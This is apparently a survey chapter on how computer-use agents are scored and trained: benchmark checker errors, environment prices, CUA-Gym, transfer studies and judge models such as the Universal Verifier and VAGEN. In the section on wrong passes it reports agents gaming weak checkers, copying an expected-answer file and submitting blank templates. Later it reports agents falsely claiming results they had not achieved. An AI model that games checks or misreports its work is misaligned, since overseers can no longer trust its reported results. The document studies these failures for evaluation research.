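The repairs didn't remove all the errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 published trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently labelled every trajectory. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

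| Benchmark | What the checker reads | Failures audited | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files and settings on the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow, a business platform | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
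| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Checker errors accounted for 10.7% of the verdicts and broken tasks for 4.7%. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the answer wrong. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error page from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. An OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine has no battery information.

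The OSWorld trajectories in this audit came from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version, but ten of 57 failure verdicts were still wrong. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 10% to 29%. The labels are also uncertain, since on the 104 trajectories that every annotator reviewed, one found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and another found 20.2%.

WorkArena's clean result is consistent with its tasks, whose checkers read named database fields that usually have one right value and need no interpretation. But the result comes from 24 trajectories, so the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

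Suppose an agent scores 60% on OSWorld, and 14% of its failures are really successes, as in the audit. Its true success rate would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 65.6%, before subtracting any attempts that the checkers wrongly passed. The share of failures that are wrongly marked will probably grow as agents improve, because a better agent has fewer real failures but is still marked as failing the broken tasks.

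Wrongly marking an attempt as a failure does more harm in training than in a benchmark ranking. In a GRPO group of eight attempts with four successes, each success has an advantage of +1.00. If the checker rejects one of the four because it took an unexpected route, the group appears to have three successes, and the rejected attempt gets an advantage of −0.77. Training then makes its correct actions less likely. If the task itself is broken, all eight attempts fail and the computing power spent on them is wasted.

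### Wrong passes

Dong and colleagues didn't audit successes, so their figures don't measure how often the checkers pass bad work. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, tested this at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. For each of 38 office tasks in fields such as finance, law and engineering, they changed the most important number in a finished document, an error that would make the document useless to a client.

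None of the 38 checkers failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it a full score. The other 13 detected the wrong number but averaged it with many other items, so the total score fell by only 0.4–10.7%.

Coding models wrote these checkers, so the result doesn't measure careful human work. All of the checkers had given full marks to the reference answer, but this common test proves little, because a checker that passes everything would do the same. Shi and colleagues recommend testing each checker on a deliberately corrupted good answer before using it, and making the most important facts pass-or-fail conditions for the whole task.

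They also caught agents exploiting weak checks. One agent, asked to write two financial risk reports, found the file with the expected answers and copied the text word for word. On some tasks, an agent could submit a blank template or the unedited original file and still score above 80%.

Changing a checker so that it rejects fewer correct solutions can make it accept more incorrect ones. XLANG Lab added approximate matching for documents and web addresses, and allowed a range of shades where a task asks for a colour. The revised checkers accept valid solutions that the old ones rejected, but a looser comparison also accepts more solutions that are slightly wrong. To find out whether a checker has improved, its author needs examples of both valid and slightly wrong solutions.

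### What environments and tasks sell for

Companies that train agents buy much of this work from outside suppliers, so it has a market price. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds to train ChatGPT Agent. Their publication, SemiAnalysis, covers the AI and chip industries. The buyer can reuse a copy for later models without paying again.

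Copies of complex products cost more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like the workplace chat program Slack. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the blogger andersonbcdefg gives a higher range for copies of the project tracker Linear and the customer database Salesforce, from hundreds of thousands of dollars to occasionally millions. An individual task can cost as much as $20,000, but most stay within the $200 to $2,000 mentioned earlier. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to an environment.

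The computing power spent on a task can exceed its price. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated it like this:

one training run = 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

five runs = $2,400

This was a forecast for the following year. At the time, an attempt at an advanced task took about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 for all five runs. The $15 was the price customers paid for output from the model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues argue that a lab gives up that income when it uses its chips for training, but the direct cost of running them is lower. Their company, Mechanize, builds expensive tasks, so it benefits if labs accept that cheap ones are wasteful. Even at much lower figures, though, a checker with a serious fault can waste more money in computing than it cost to write.

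Consider a developer who wants to train an agent on 20 websites with 50 tasks each:

20 copies × $20,000 = $400,000

1,000 tasks × $200 to $2,000 = $200,000 to $2 million

The environments and tasks cost $600,000 to $2.4 million in total, and computing at $2,400 per task adds another $2.4 million. Exclusive rights could raise the first figure to as much as $12 million. None of this includes repairs. A copied website stays the same when the real one changes, so the agent may end up practising on an old layout.

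Each extra application in this example costs between $30,000 and $120,000. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which would pay for at least 8,000 applications at those prices. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a large lab from covering popular software. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought quality control was the harder problem, and one researcher complained that many suppliers just have a model throw together a buggy website. The price matters more for software with few users. A firm that has its own booking system, used by 30 employees, is unlikely to spend $30,000 teaching an agent to use it, and labs have little reason to do so either.

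These prices mostly date from around the start of 2026. Coding models have since improved, which has probably lowered the cost of a simple copy more than that of a reliable checker.

### Where a checker can exist

Checkers would be difficult to use in some settings, whatever the budget. To use one in reinforcement learning, a developer must be able to read the end state, reset the environment and run many copies of it at once.

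| Setting | Can a program read the end state? | Can it reset the environment? | Can many copies run at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop in a virtual machine | Yes, from files and settings, though some programs encrypt them | Yes, from a saved snapshot | Yes |
| Phone emulator | Usually, from the apps' files and databases | Yes, from a saved state | Yes |
| Copied website | Yes, because the builder controls the database | Yes | Yes |
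| Live website | Only what the site shows a visitor | No, since orders and messages stay sent | Rarely, because many sites block robots |
| Business software without a readable back end | Only from the screen | Only if the owner provides a test copy | Only as far as accounts and licences allow |
| Work judged by taste | It can read the file but not judge its quality | Yes | Yes |

OSWorld belongs in the top row. It therefore concentrates on Ubuntu and open-source programs, which make it easier to set up a task and inspect the result. It also adapts 43 tasks to Windows, but for copyright reasons users have to activate the software themselves.

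Running many copies at once makes evaluation much faster. An OSWorld evaluation used to take more than ten hours. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a benchmark that extends the OSWorld framework to Windows, spread its tests over rented cloud computers and finished in about 20 minutes. XLANG Lab followed that example, and OSWorld can now run 50 virtual machines at a time. AndroidWorld is the equivalent benchmark for phones.

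With live websites, the obstacle is often a company's commercial interest. Kourabi and Patel write that Amazon blocks ChatGPT's agent because shoppers who send an agent never see the advertisements. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has also sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes it harder for competitors to build copies of them.

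Business software varies in whether a checker can read its records. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described an accounting and purchasing system with no back end for an agent to connect to, so the agent has to work through the screen. A checker would face the same difficulty. But WorkArena's checkers read the records of ServiceNow, which is also business software, without a detected error. The company that owns a product can usually see its data even when outsiders can't, which is one reason for AI labs to partner with software companies.

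Work judged by taste has the opposite problem from a live website. A developer can give a thousand agents the same folder of documents and ask each for a memo, but no program can determine which memo a good lawyer would sign. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), which describes a model for office work, puts most professional work in this category, including due-diligence memos and litigation timelines. A program can confirm that such a memo exists and contains certain figures, and Scale's altered documents passed roughly this kind of check.

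### Repeatable as well as checkable

In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why agents had improved more slowly at using computers than at coding and mathematics. Computer tasks seem easy to check, since a person can see whether an item has been ordered or taxes have been submitted. Patel answered that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many agents can attempt it in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. A thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a code repository, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried to go through the same checkout.

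GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and the comparison is fair only if they all start from the same state. With Erdil and colleagues' figures of 64 attempts per run and five runs, the agent attempts each task 320 times. On a live shop, that would mean placing hundreds of orders for the same product. Even if the shop allowed it, each order would change the stock and the account's history for later attempts.

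Slow progress is weak evidence for this explanation, however, because it has other possible causes. Dwarkesh Patel mentions that early training includes less good visual material and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Progress also wasn't slow on OSWorld, where the best score rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 60.8% in July 2025. OSWorld is a repeatable environment, so that rise is compatible with the argument. But XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success mainly to large collections of human demonstrations, and an agent can learn from those without a checker or a reset.

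The best reply is that a task only has to be repeatable where the agent practises, not where it works. A developer can reset a copy of an online shop as often as necessary, then send the trained agent to the real one. Dwarkesh Patel accepts this for computer use, and expects a lot of progress once models can write accurate copies of applications. If a copy is faithful, moving to the original is much more like doing a new task in the same environment than like entering a new environment.

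The reply is much weaker for goals such as winning an election, winning a court case or building a company. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the events with one decision changed. An agent could become good at these only if skills from repeatable tasks carried over, which Dwarkesh Patel treats as an open question. His essay cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks may not prepare agents for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it.

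The controlled experiments with small models in text worlds are more direct evidence. In those experiments, practice in one environment did little to improve performance in others. If the same is true of real software, an agent will need to practise in a copy of nearly every program it is meant to use well. At $30,000 or more per program, most software will get a copy only if machines can write both the copy and its checkers.

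## CUA-Gym: checkers written by machines for 110 environments

CUA-Gym, released in May 2026, uses coding agents to write the tasks, the checkers and many of the imitation applications. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 32,112 tasks in 110 environments. Sixteen of the environments are desktop programs, and the other 94 imitate web applications such as Slack and Gmail. Each task has its own checker, as in OSWorld, but CUA-Gym has 87 times as many tasks.

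The team first had PhD-level experts write the tasks. Wang (2026), in *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents*, recalls that each expert finished three to five a day. At that rate, one person would need 26 to 43 years to write 32,112 tasks. Almost all the experts used a coding agent in another window to draft a checker, run it and fix the errors, so the team decided to automate that loop.

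### One task and three agents

One of the published tasks uses a spreadsheet with the employee IDs 42, 7, 1356, 890 and 15. The agent has to write formulas that pad each ID to five digits with the TEXT function, so that 42 becomes 00042. CUA-Gym builds the task like this:

1. An agent called the Generator writes two programs. One creates the starting workbook, in which the column for padded IDs is empty. The other creates a finished workbook, with =TEXT(A2,"00000") in the first cell and matching formulas below. Each program runs on its own virtual machine.
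2. A second agent, the Discriminator, writes the checker. It can read the task and inspect the two workbooks, but it has no access to the Generator's programs.
3. A third agent, the Orchestrator, runs the checker on both machines. It accepts the task only if both programs ran without errors, the starting workbook scores exactly 0, the finished one scores exactly 1, and the checker uses no forbidden shortcut, such as awarding points just because a file exists.
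4. If any condition fails, the Discriminator reports what went wrong and the agents try again. After five failed rounds, the program drops the task. Most tasks that get this far have ambiguous instructions or ask for something impossible.

The checker for this task gives 0.4 for the first formula, 0.3 for the other four, and 0.3 for referring to the right cells. An agent that fills in only the first cell therefore scores 0.46.

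Wang and colleagues used separate agents to build the finished workbook and write the checker. An agent that does both knows exactly what its program put in the workbook, so it tends to test for those details instead of whether the task is done. The checker could then reject a correct solution that was reached in another way.

Separation doesn't prevent every mistake. The published checker looks for five zeros in a row in the text of each formula. A formula with six zeros in a row would therefore score 1, even though it produces six-digit IDs. The formula =TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5)) produces the correct IDs but would score only 0.3, because its text contains only one zero. The Orchestrator missed both errors because it tests the checker only on an untouched workbook and a perfect one. Testing it on a slightly spoiled answer, as Scale AI's researchers recommend, could have exposed the first error.

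### What the filters remove

Accepted tasks go through two more filters. In the first, models from several families vote on whether the request is clear, the set-up works and the checker is hard to exploit. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks.

In the second filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times. The checker and a judge model, which uses the final screenshot, both score every attempt. If Claude never succeeds, the program removes the task as probably impossible. It also removes some of the tasks that Claude solves immediately. If the checker and the judge disagree, the task goes back to the Discriminator for repair. This filter removed another 1,278 tasks, bringing the total rejected by both filters to about 12% of the tasks that the three agents had accepted.

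The second filter can't distinguish an impossible task from one that is too hard for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it removes some of the tasks from which a stronger model could learn the most. Wang considers difficult, realistic tasks the main unsolved problem. He found that writing a good request with a believable starting situation was harder than writing the checker.

### Web applications that a program can reset

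The team first tried live web services, with scripts that created accounts automatically, but couldn't get enough fresh, separate copies for training. Wang concluded that an agent can practise on an imitation as long as the imitation responds to clicks and typing like the original.

Wang and colleagues chose which software to imitate using a US government classification of occupations and Anthropic's data on how people use software. The 94 applications include imitations of Slack, Jira, Salesforce, Amazon and a hospital records system. One coding agent writes a specification from the original's documentation and screenshots, a second builds the application, and a third tries every button and form and reports faults to the second. The median application has about 5,700 lines of code and 14 views.

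Every imitation keeps its data in one structured record, which other programs can use in three ways:

- **Set.** A set-up program can load any starting data. The same mail application can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another.
- **Read.** A checker can request the starting data, the current data and a list of differences. To check whether the agent renamed a Slack channel, it looks up the channel's name in that list.
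- **Reset.** One command restores the default data.

Each attempt also has a session number that keeps its changes separate, so many agents can use the same application at once without seeing one another's messages. This provides the repeatable starting point that GRPO requires, which a live shop does not offer.

The imitations have no login pages, real payments, network delays or rare server failures, so an agent trained on them gets no practice with these. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, preserve more of the real websites by recording what they send to the browser and replaying it, which also gives every attempt the same pages. They combine these recordings with websites written by a model.

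### What the trained agents gained

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, on 10,858 of the tasks. The models first learned from 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were then trained with GSPO, a method closely related to GRPO, making 16 attempts at each task.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before → after | Gain | WebArena, before → after | Gain |
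|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 54.5% → 62.1% | +7.6 | 40.8% → 44.5% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 62.2% → 72.6% | +10.4 | 54.0% → 56.0% | +2.0 |

After training, the smaller model matched the untrained larger one on OSWorld-Verified. Copying Claude in the first stage doesn't explain the smaller model's gain, because it scored only about 53% after that stage. Wang's own account puts the larger model's final score at 70.2% instead of 72.6%, which would make that model's gain 8 points.

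The practice took five days for each model, on 192 graphics processors for the smaller and 512 for the larger. That is about two and six processor-hours per training task, respectively. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the computing cost $6 to $17 per task, far less than the $480 per training run that Erdil and colleagues forecast for advanced tasks.

Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, and it did better with more tasks. Its scores from the generated checkers rose along with its OSWorld scores. OSWorld uses separate checkers, so the agent's scores there would probably have stalled if it had mainly been exploiting faults in the generated ones.

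The smaller model improved partly by learning to combine predictable actions, such as typing a word and pressing Enter, in a single turn. This skill would be useful in any program, and it shortened the model's attempts by 33% to 45%. The reward did not depend on speed, but the model had a limited number of turns, so shorter attempts were more likely to finish in time.

### How much of this is transfer

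The OSWorld gain shows that the agent could handle new tasks in familiar programs, but it is not evidence of transfer to new software. Wang says that the 16 desktop programs in CUA-Gym come from OSWorld, so the agent had practised in the programs it was tested on. The improvement was also uneven. In Wang's breakdown, the larger model rose from 15 to 21 successes on 23 word-processing tasks but fell from 12 to 10 on 15 email tasks.

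WebArena is a better test because its websites share no code with the 94 imitations, though some of them are similar. WebArena includes GitLab, a forum modelled on Reddit, and a shop with management pages, while CUA-Gym's imitations include GitLab, Reddit and the management side of Shopify. For GitLab at least, the agent practised on a copy and was tested on the original software, which is useful but a smaller step than moving to an unknown kind of application. The gains are also small. Two percentage points is about 16 of WebArena's 812 tasks, and Wang and colleagues trained each of their largest models only once.

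A project from September 2026 made the comparison that CUA-Gym lacks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, built training tasks for 16 desktop programs. Eight of these are in OSWorld, and the other eight, which include the 3D editor Blender and the audio editor Audacity, are not. The agent could use the mouse and keyboard or type special commands for each program. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from successful attempts and then took 244 OSWorld tasks, scored by OSWorld's own checkers:

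| Programs used in training | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| The eight outside OSWorld | 27.4% |
| Those eight and OSWorld's eight | 40.2% |

Training in other programs raised the agent's score by 3.2 points, a fifth of the 16 points it gained when training included the tested programs. The true share might be somewhat higher, because the agent trained on all 16 programs also had more examples. It might also be close to zero, since 3.2 points is only about eight tasks. Small models in text environments kept less than a tenth of their gain when they moved to a new environment, so this result is similar or slightly better.

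The agent also learned very little about using a mouse and keyboard, compared with how much it learned about using the special commands. When Shi and colleagues took the commands away, the agent trained on all 16 programs scored 23.4%, compared with 21.7% for the untrained model.

### More environments or more examples

If training an agent in one program barely helps it in others, a developer might get better results by spreading the same amount of training across many programs. Wang and colleagues tested this with the 35-billion-parameter model. Repeating reinforcement learning for each condition would have been too expensive, so they fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

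| Condition | Environments | Attempts in total | Attempts per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Mid | 80 | 3,000 | 38 |
| Broad | 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

Going from narrow to mid changes only the breadth of training and modestly improved the score on OSWorld-Verified, while going from mid to broad changes only the number of attempts and improved it substantially more. Wang and colleagues took the training environments from their collection of imitation web applications, whereas OSWorld consists mostly of desktop software, so the benefit of breadth extended to programs quite unlike most of those used in training.

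*CUA-GYM* also claims that extra attempts can't make up for a lack of environments. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it has no condition with 10 environments and 6,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts helped more than multiplying the environments by eight, so that missing condition might have outperformed the mid one. It is safer to conclude that more environments and more attempts both help.

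An experiment on real websites supports the same conclusion. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) collected 292,092 tasks on 127,645 live websites and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Most of these tasks have no checker, so a model wrote a rubric (a list of criteria) for each one, and GPT-4o judged whether an attempt met every item. The training used only the successful attempts. Unlike GRPO, it didn't compare attempts at the same task, so changes to a page between visits mattered less.

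The test had 1,167 tasks, each on a different website that was absent from training. Bai and colleagues divided the web into 24 topic areas and removed half of them from the training set, which left 53% of its tasks.

| Training set | Best success rate on new websites | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | |
| Half the topic areas | 31.0% | +4.8 |
| All the topic areas | 34.5% | +8.3 |

Half the topics produced a little over half the gain. The supplement to *WebGym* gives the 34.5% as the average of two runs, each 0.4 points from that average, so the 3.5-point difference is probably not due to chance.

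Bai and colleagues argue that the loss came from having fewer topics, not fewer tasks. About 150,000 tasks remained for only 36,000 training attempts, so the agent rarely had to repeat one. That is true of easy tasks but not of hard ones, which made up about 1 in 31 tasks in the whole collection but 3 in 10 attempts. If hard tasks were equally common in the removed topics, roughly 5,000 remained for 10,800 attempts. The agent would have practised each about twice, compared with about once in the full set. Bai and colleagues think that repeating hard tasks leads to overfitting, so some of the 3.5-point loss may come from repetition.

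Other choices mattered at least as much as breadth. When the agent practised on the natural mix of tasks, most of which are easy, its score rose from 34.5% to 38.2%. A tighter limit on steps during training then raised it to 42.9%. However, the same kind of judge scored both training and test, so the agent may also have become better at satisfying the judge.

### Training on a single workflow

NVIDIA (2026), by contrast, trained a model on one procedure. Its November 2026 tutorial, *Post-Train NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Super VL for Specialized Computer-Use Agents*, uses a small customer-support web application in which the agent has to find a customer's record, copy the right details into a form, set the priority and save the request. A checker scores the result, and GRPO uses the score to train the model.

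Success on 20 held-out tasks rose from 50% to 85%. The trained model solved seven tasks that the original had failed, and failed none that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, all seven changes would go in the same direction only about one time in 64.

NVIDIA also compared the two models' actions on an example task. The original model found the right customer and entered the right details, but saved the request with Normal priority instead of Urgent. The trained model set the priority to Urgent before saving. A large gain can therefore come from correcting one small mistake in a procedure that the model otherwise performs correctly.

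This is useful to a company that runs the same procedure thousands of times. But all 20 test tasks come from the same workflow, so the result shows only that the correction carried over to new customers and requests. The agent may have learned to check every field against its instructions, which would help with any form, or it may have learned only to change the priority menu on this one. A test on a different form would help show which it learned.

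### What each new application still needs

A third project, *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), focuses on inspecting programs. It used a coding agent to write an inspection module for each of 33 desktop applications. Each module is a set of commands (17.7 on average) that report facts about the program, such as its bookmarks, settings or the contents of a saved file. Checkers for individual tasks combine these commands, with about seven checks per task, so the code for reading a program doesn't have to be rewritten for each task.

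The modules are also tested and repaired. A strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application, and both the checker and a judge model score the result. When they disagree and the checker is at fault, a coding agent corrects it and runs it again on the same saved result. Unlike CUA-Gym's three-agent loop, this process tests checkers on real attempts, including imperfect ones. If the judge is wrong, however, the repair could introduce an error.

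| | CUA-Gym | OpenComputer | CUA-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 16 desktop, 94 imitation web | 33 desktop | 16 desktop |
| What scores an attempt | A separate program for each task | Checks for each task, built on a shared module | A judge model |
| What machines prepare for each application | A guide for the coding agents and, for web applications, the whole imitation | An inspection module, its tests and practice runs for repairs | Installation, special commands, and code that updates the screen after a command |

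Coding agents do most of this work in all three projects, but they have to repeat much of it for every application because each one has its own peculiarities. Each of CUA-Gym's guides includes a list of "bitter lessons" from earlier failures. For example, in the software library that reads spreadsheets, setting "showDropDown" to false makes the drop-down arrow appear. A coding agent that didn't know this could write a checker that rejects every correct answer. This lesson doesn't help with Photoshop or an accounting system.

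Wei and colleagues tested existing agents on their 1,000 tasks, and the results suggest that some depend heavily on familiar tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 68.3% on OpenComputer. EvoCUA-8B, a small model built for computer use, fell from 46.1% to 10.9%, and GUI-OWL-1.5-8B fell from 52.3% to 5.7%. Unfamiliar applications are only one possible cause of these drops. Wei and colleagues also favoured tasks with many steps, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every check, so weaker models would probably have scored lower even in programs they knew.

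Automation makes checkers cheaper, since CUA-Gym can produce thousands of them without an expert writing each one. This weakens the argument that most software is too obscure to be worth building a training environment for. A firm with its own booking system might get an imitation of it and a few hundred tasks for the cost of computing, if it can give a coding agent the documentation and screenshots that the agent would normally find on the web.

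Even when machines write the checkers, each task still needs its own. An agent trained with CUA-Gym learns from 10,858 separate success signals, and the evidence from CUA-Universe suggests that most of the improvement is limited to the programs those signals came from. The method extends learning to more domains mainly by building signals in them, and less by helping skills transfer.

CUA-Gym's checkers also share the limits of hand-written ones. They read the final state, so an agent that deleted a customer's records and then retyped them could get full marks. They can't score work judged by taste or many tasks on live websites. *WebGym* covers more than a thousand times as many sites as CUA-Gym has environments, but it had to rely on a model's judgement for most tasks.

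## Model judges in place of checkers: the Universal Verifier and judges that inspect the computer

A judge model can score an attempt even if the task has no checker. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), Pan, Zhang and colleagues used a general judge in place of a checker, both to determine when an agent should reflect and retry and to choose which attempts to fine-tune an agent on.

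*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of early judges on 1,302 web attempts labelled by experts. No judge, including Pan and colleagues', had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed had actually failed. Rosset and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, built the Universal Verifier to do better.

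### How the Universal Verifier scores an attempt

The Universal Verifier judges web tasks from the agent's actions, its final answer and every screenshot. It works roughly like this:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task description alone. In early versions, one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the program keeps the best few for every criterion. This way, a detail that appeared only briefly in the middle of a long attempt still gets examined.
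3. A model scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and words and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose a false claim. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%.
4. A separate step looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra product in the shopping cart.
5. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

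The result is two scores. The outcome is pass or fail, from step 5. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available

Some criteria count only when a condition is met. For example, if a task asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the points for the price count only if such a flight exists.

To set the process score, the verifier sorts failures by whether the agent could have prevented them. The agent loses no process points for a login wall, a CAPTCHA or a sold-out product, as long as it reports the problem clearly. It loses points for choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one try. An agent that finds the right item but can't get past a login wall passes on process and fails on outcome.

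The verifier also avoids penalising one mistake several times. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. It lost points for wrongly choosing Timberlake over Kirkpatrick but kept the points for correctly looking up Timberlake's net worth, although the outcome was still a failure.

Judging a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, though most can run at the same time.

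### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Microsoft's own experts labelled 140 of the attempts, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two older judges. A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge passes, and a false negative is a successful attempt that it fails.

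| Judge and underlying model | False positives, Microsoft set | False negatives, Microsoft set | False positives, Browserbase set | False negatives, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

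Giving the older judges a newer model made them stricter, so they passed fewer failures (false positives) but rejected more successes (false negatives). The Universal Verifier used the same model and had fewer false positives than either judge on both sets. It also had fewer false negatives on the Microsoft set, so its advantage there comes from its design and not just from strictness. On the Browserbase set, however, it had the highest false-negative rate in the table.

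The 1% figure is probably optimistic, because the verifier's designer spent three weeks and 32 experiments improving its agreement with the labels on those same 140 attempts. The Browserbase figures have a different weakness, because they use labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. When the annotators judged without seeing either, the false-positive rate was 5%, but the verifier rejected 62% of the attempts they considered successful.

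After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotators changed about one in six of their outcome judgments, and 31 of those 34 changes were from success to failure. Some of the changes were clearly right. For example, one agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and an annotator accepted its result until reading in the verifier's reasons that the same list included a cheaper car. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish such deference from real corrections.

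This affects the claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with one another. Rosset and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The verifier scored 0.58 against the later labels, and the annotators scored 0.53 to 0.57 against each other. Against the independent labels, the verifier scored 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators.

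The choice of judge can greatly change a benchmark result. GPT-5 succeeded on 90.6% of WebVoyager's tasks according to that benchmark's own judge, and on 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, the rates were 74.6% and 37.9%. If the Universal Verifier is too strict, the true rates lie between the two judges' figures.

Rosset and colleagues didn't train an agent on these scores. A low false-positive rate should make them useful for choosing training examples, because counting a failed attempt as a success would train the agent on a mistake, which is worse than losing a good example.

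### Is a written rubric a task-specific check?

In one sense it is, because a rubric lists what one task requires, and a rubric for buying face wash is useless for finding a flight. A rubric can also reject valid work, as some of OSWorld's checkers do. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An earlier version of the rubric writer added points for ticket prices and web links, which nobody had requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but passed with 5 out of 6 under a corrected rubric.

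A checker needs code to read each application's files or database, whereas the rubric requires only the wording of the task, and a model interprets the screenshots. A new rubric therefore takes a few model calls, even for a website that the developer has never seen.

But the model has to know what counts as success in that software. If an accounting program keeps an invoice as a draft until someone posts it, a model that doesn't know this might write "the invoice is saved" and pass an unfinished task. Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier only on the web, so it may not work in other software. Its roughly 2,000 lines of instructions include rules about checkouts and blocked pages, and spreadsheets or video editors would probably need their own rules.

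Writing those rules may not take long. Rosset and colleagues deleted the instructions and had a coding agent write new ones from their general principles. The agent reached 70% of the expert's level of agreement in about a day. It mostly made small corrections and missed the larger design changes that had helped the expert most.

Each rubric is specific to its task, but no person has to do task-specific work to produce it. The remaining problem for an agent meant to learn in many domains is that the judge's verdicts may be wrong in software where nobody has compared them with human judgments.

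### VAGEN: opening the program to look

Screenshots can't settle every task. A file may have the wrong contents, or a menu may close before the agent's click takes effect. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, therefore let the judge use the computer after the agent has finished. Their judge, VAGEN, is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a set of tools, and it tries the cheapest evidence first:

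1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes.
2. If the result is still unclear, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If those don't settle it either, it runs commands or uses the mouse and keyboard to inspect the computer.

In one example, an agent had to turn on Do Not Disturb in Ubuntu. It opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent announced that it had turned the setting on.

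The saved screenshots from before and after the click didn't show whether it had worked, so a judge limited to them could not have known. VAGEN checked the live desktop and saw a notification about software updates, which suggested that the click had failed. After opening the wrong menu, it clicked the clock and found the switch still off. It then ran several commands to confirm this and marked the attempt as failed.

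Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other judges on 361 OSWorld tasks. The judges and the agent whose attempts they judged all used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Judge | Main evidence | Agreement with OSWorld's checkers | Agreement with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 77.2% | 83.7% |
| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots, the agent's text and its actions | 78.1% | 84.7% |
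| ProRe | Inspection of the live computer | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| VAGEN | Screenshots, then the live computer if needed | 83.1% | 92.9% |

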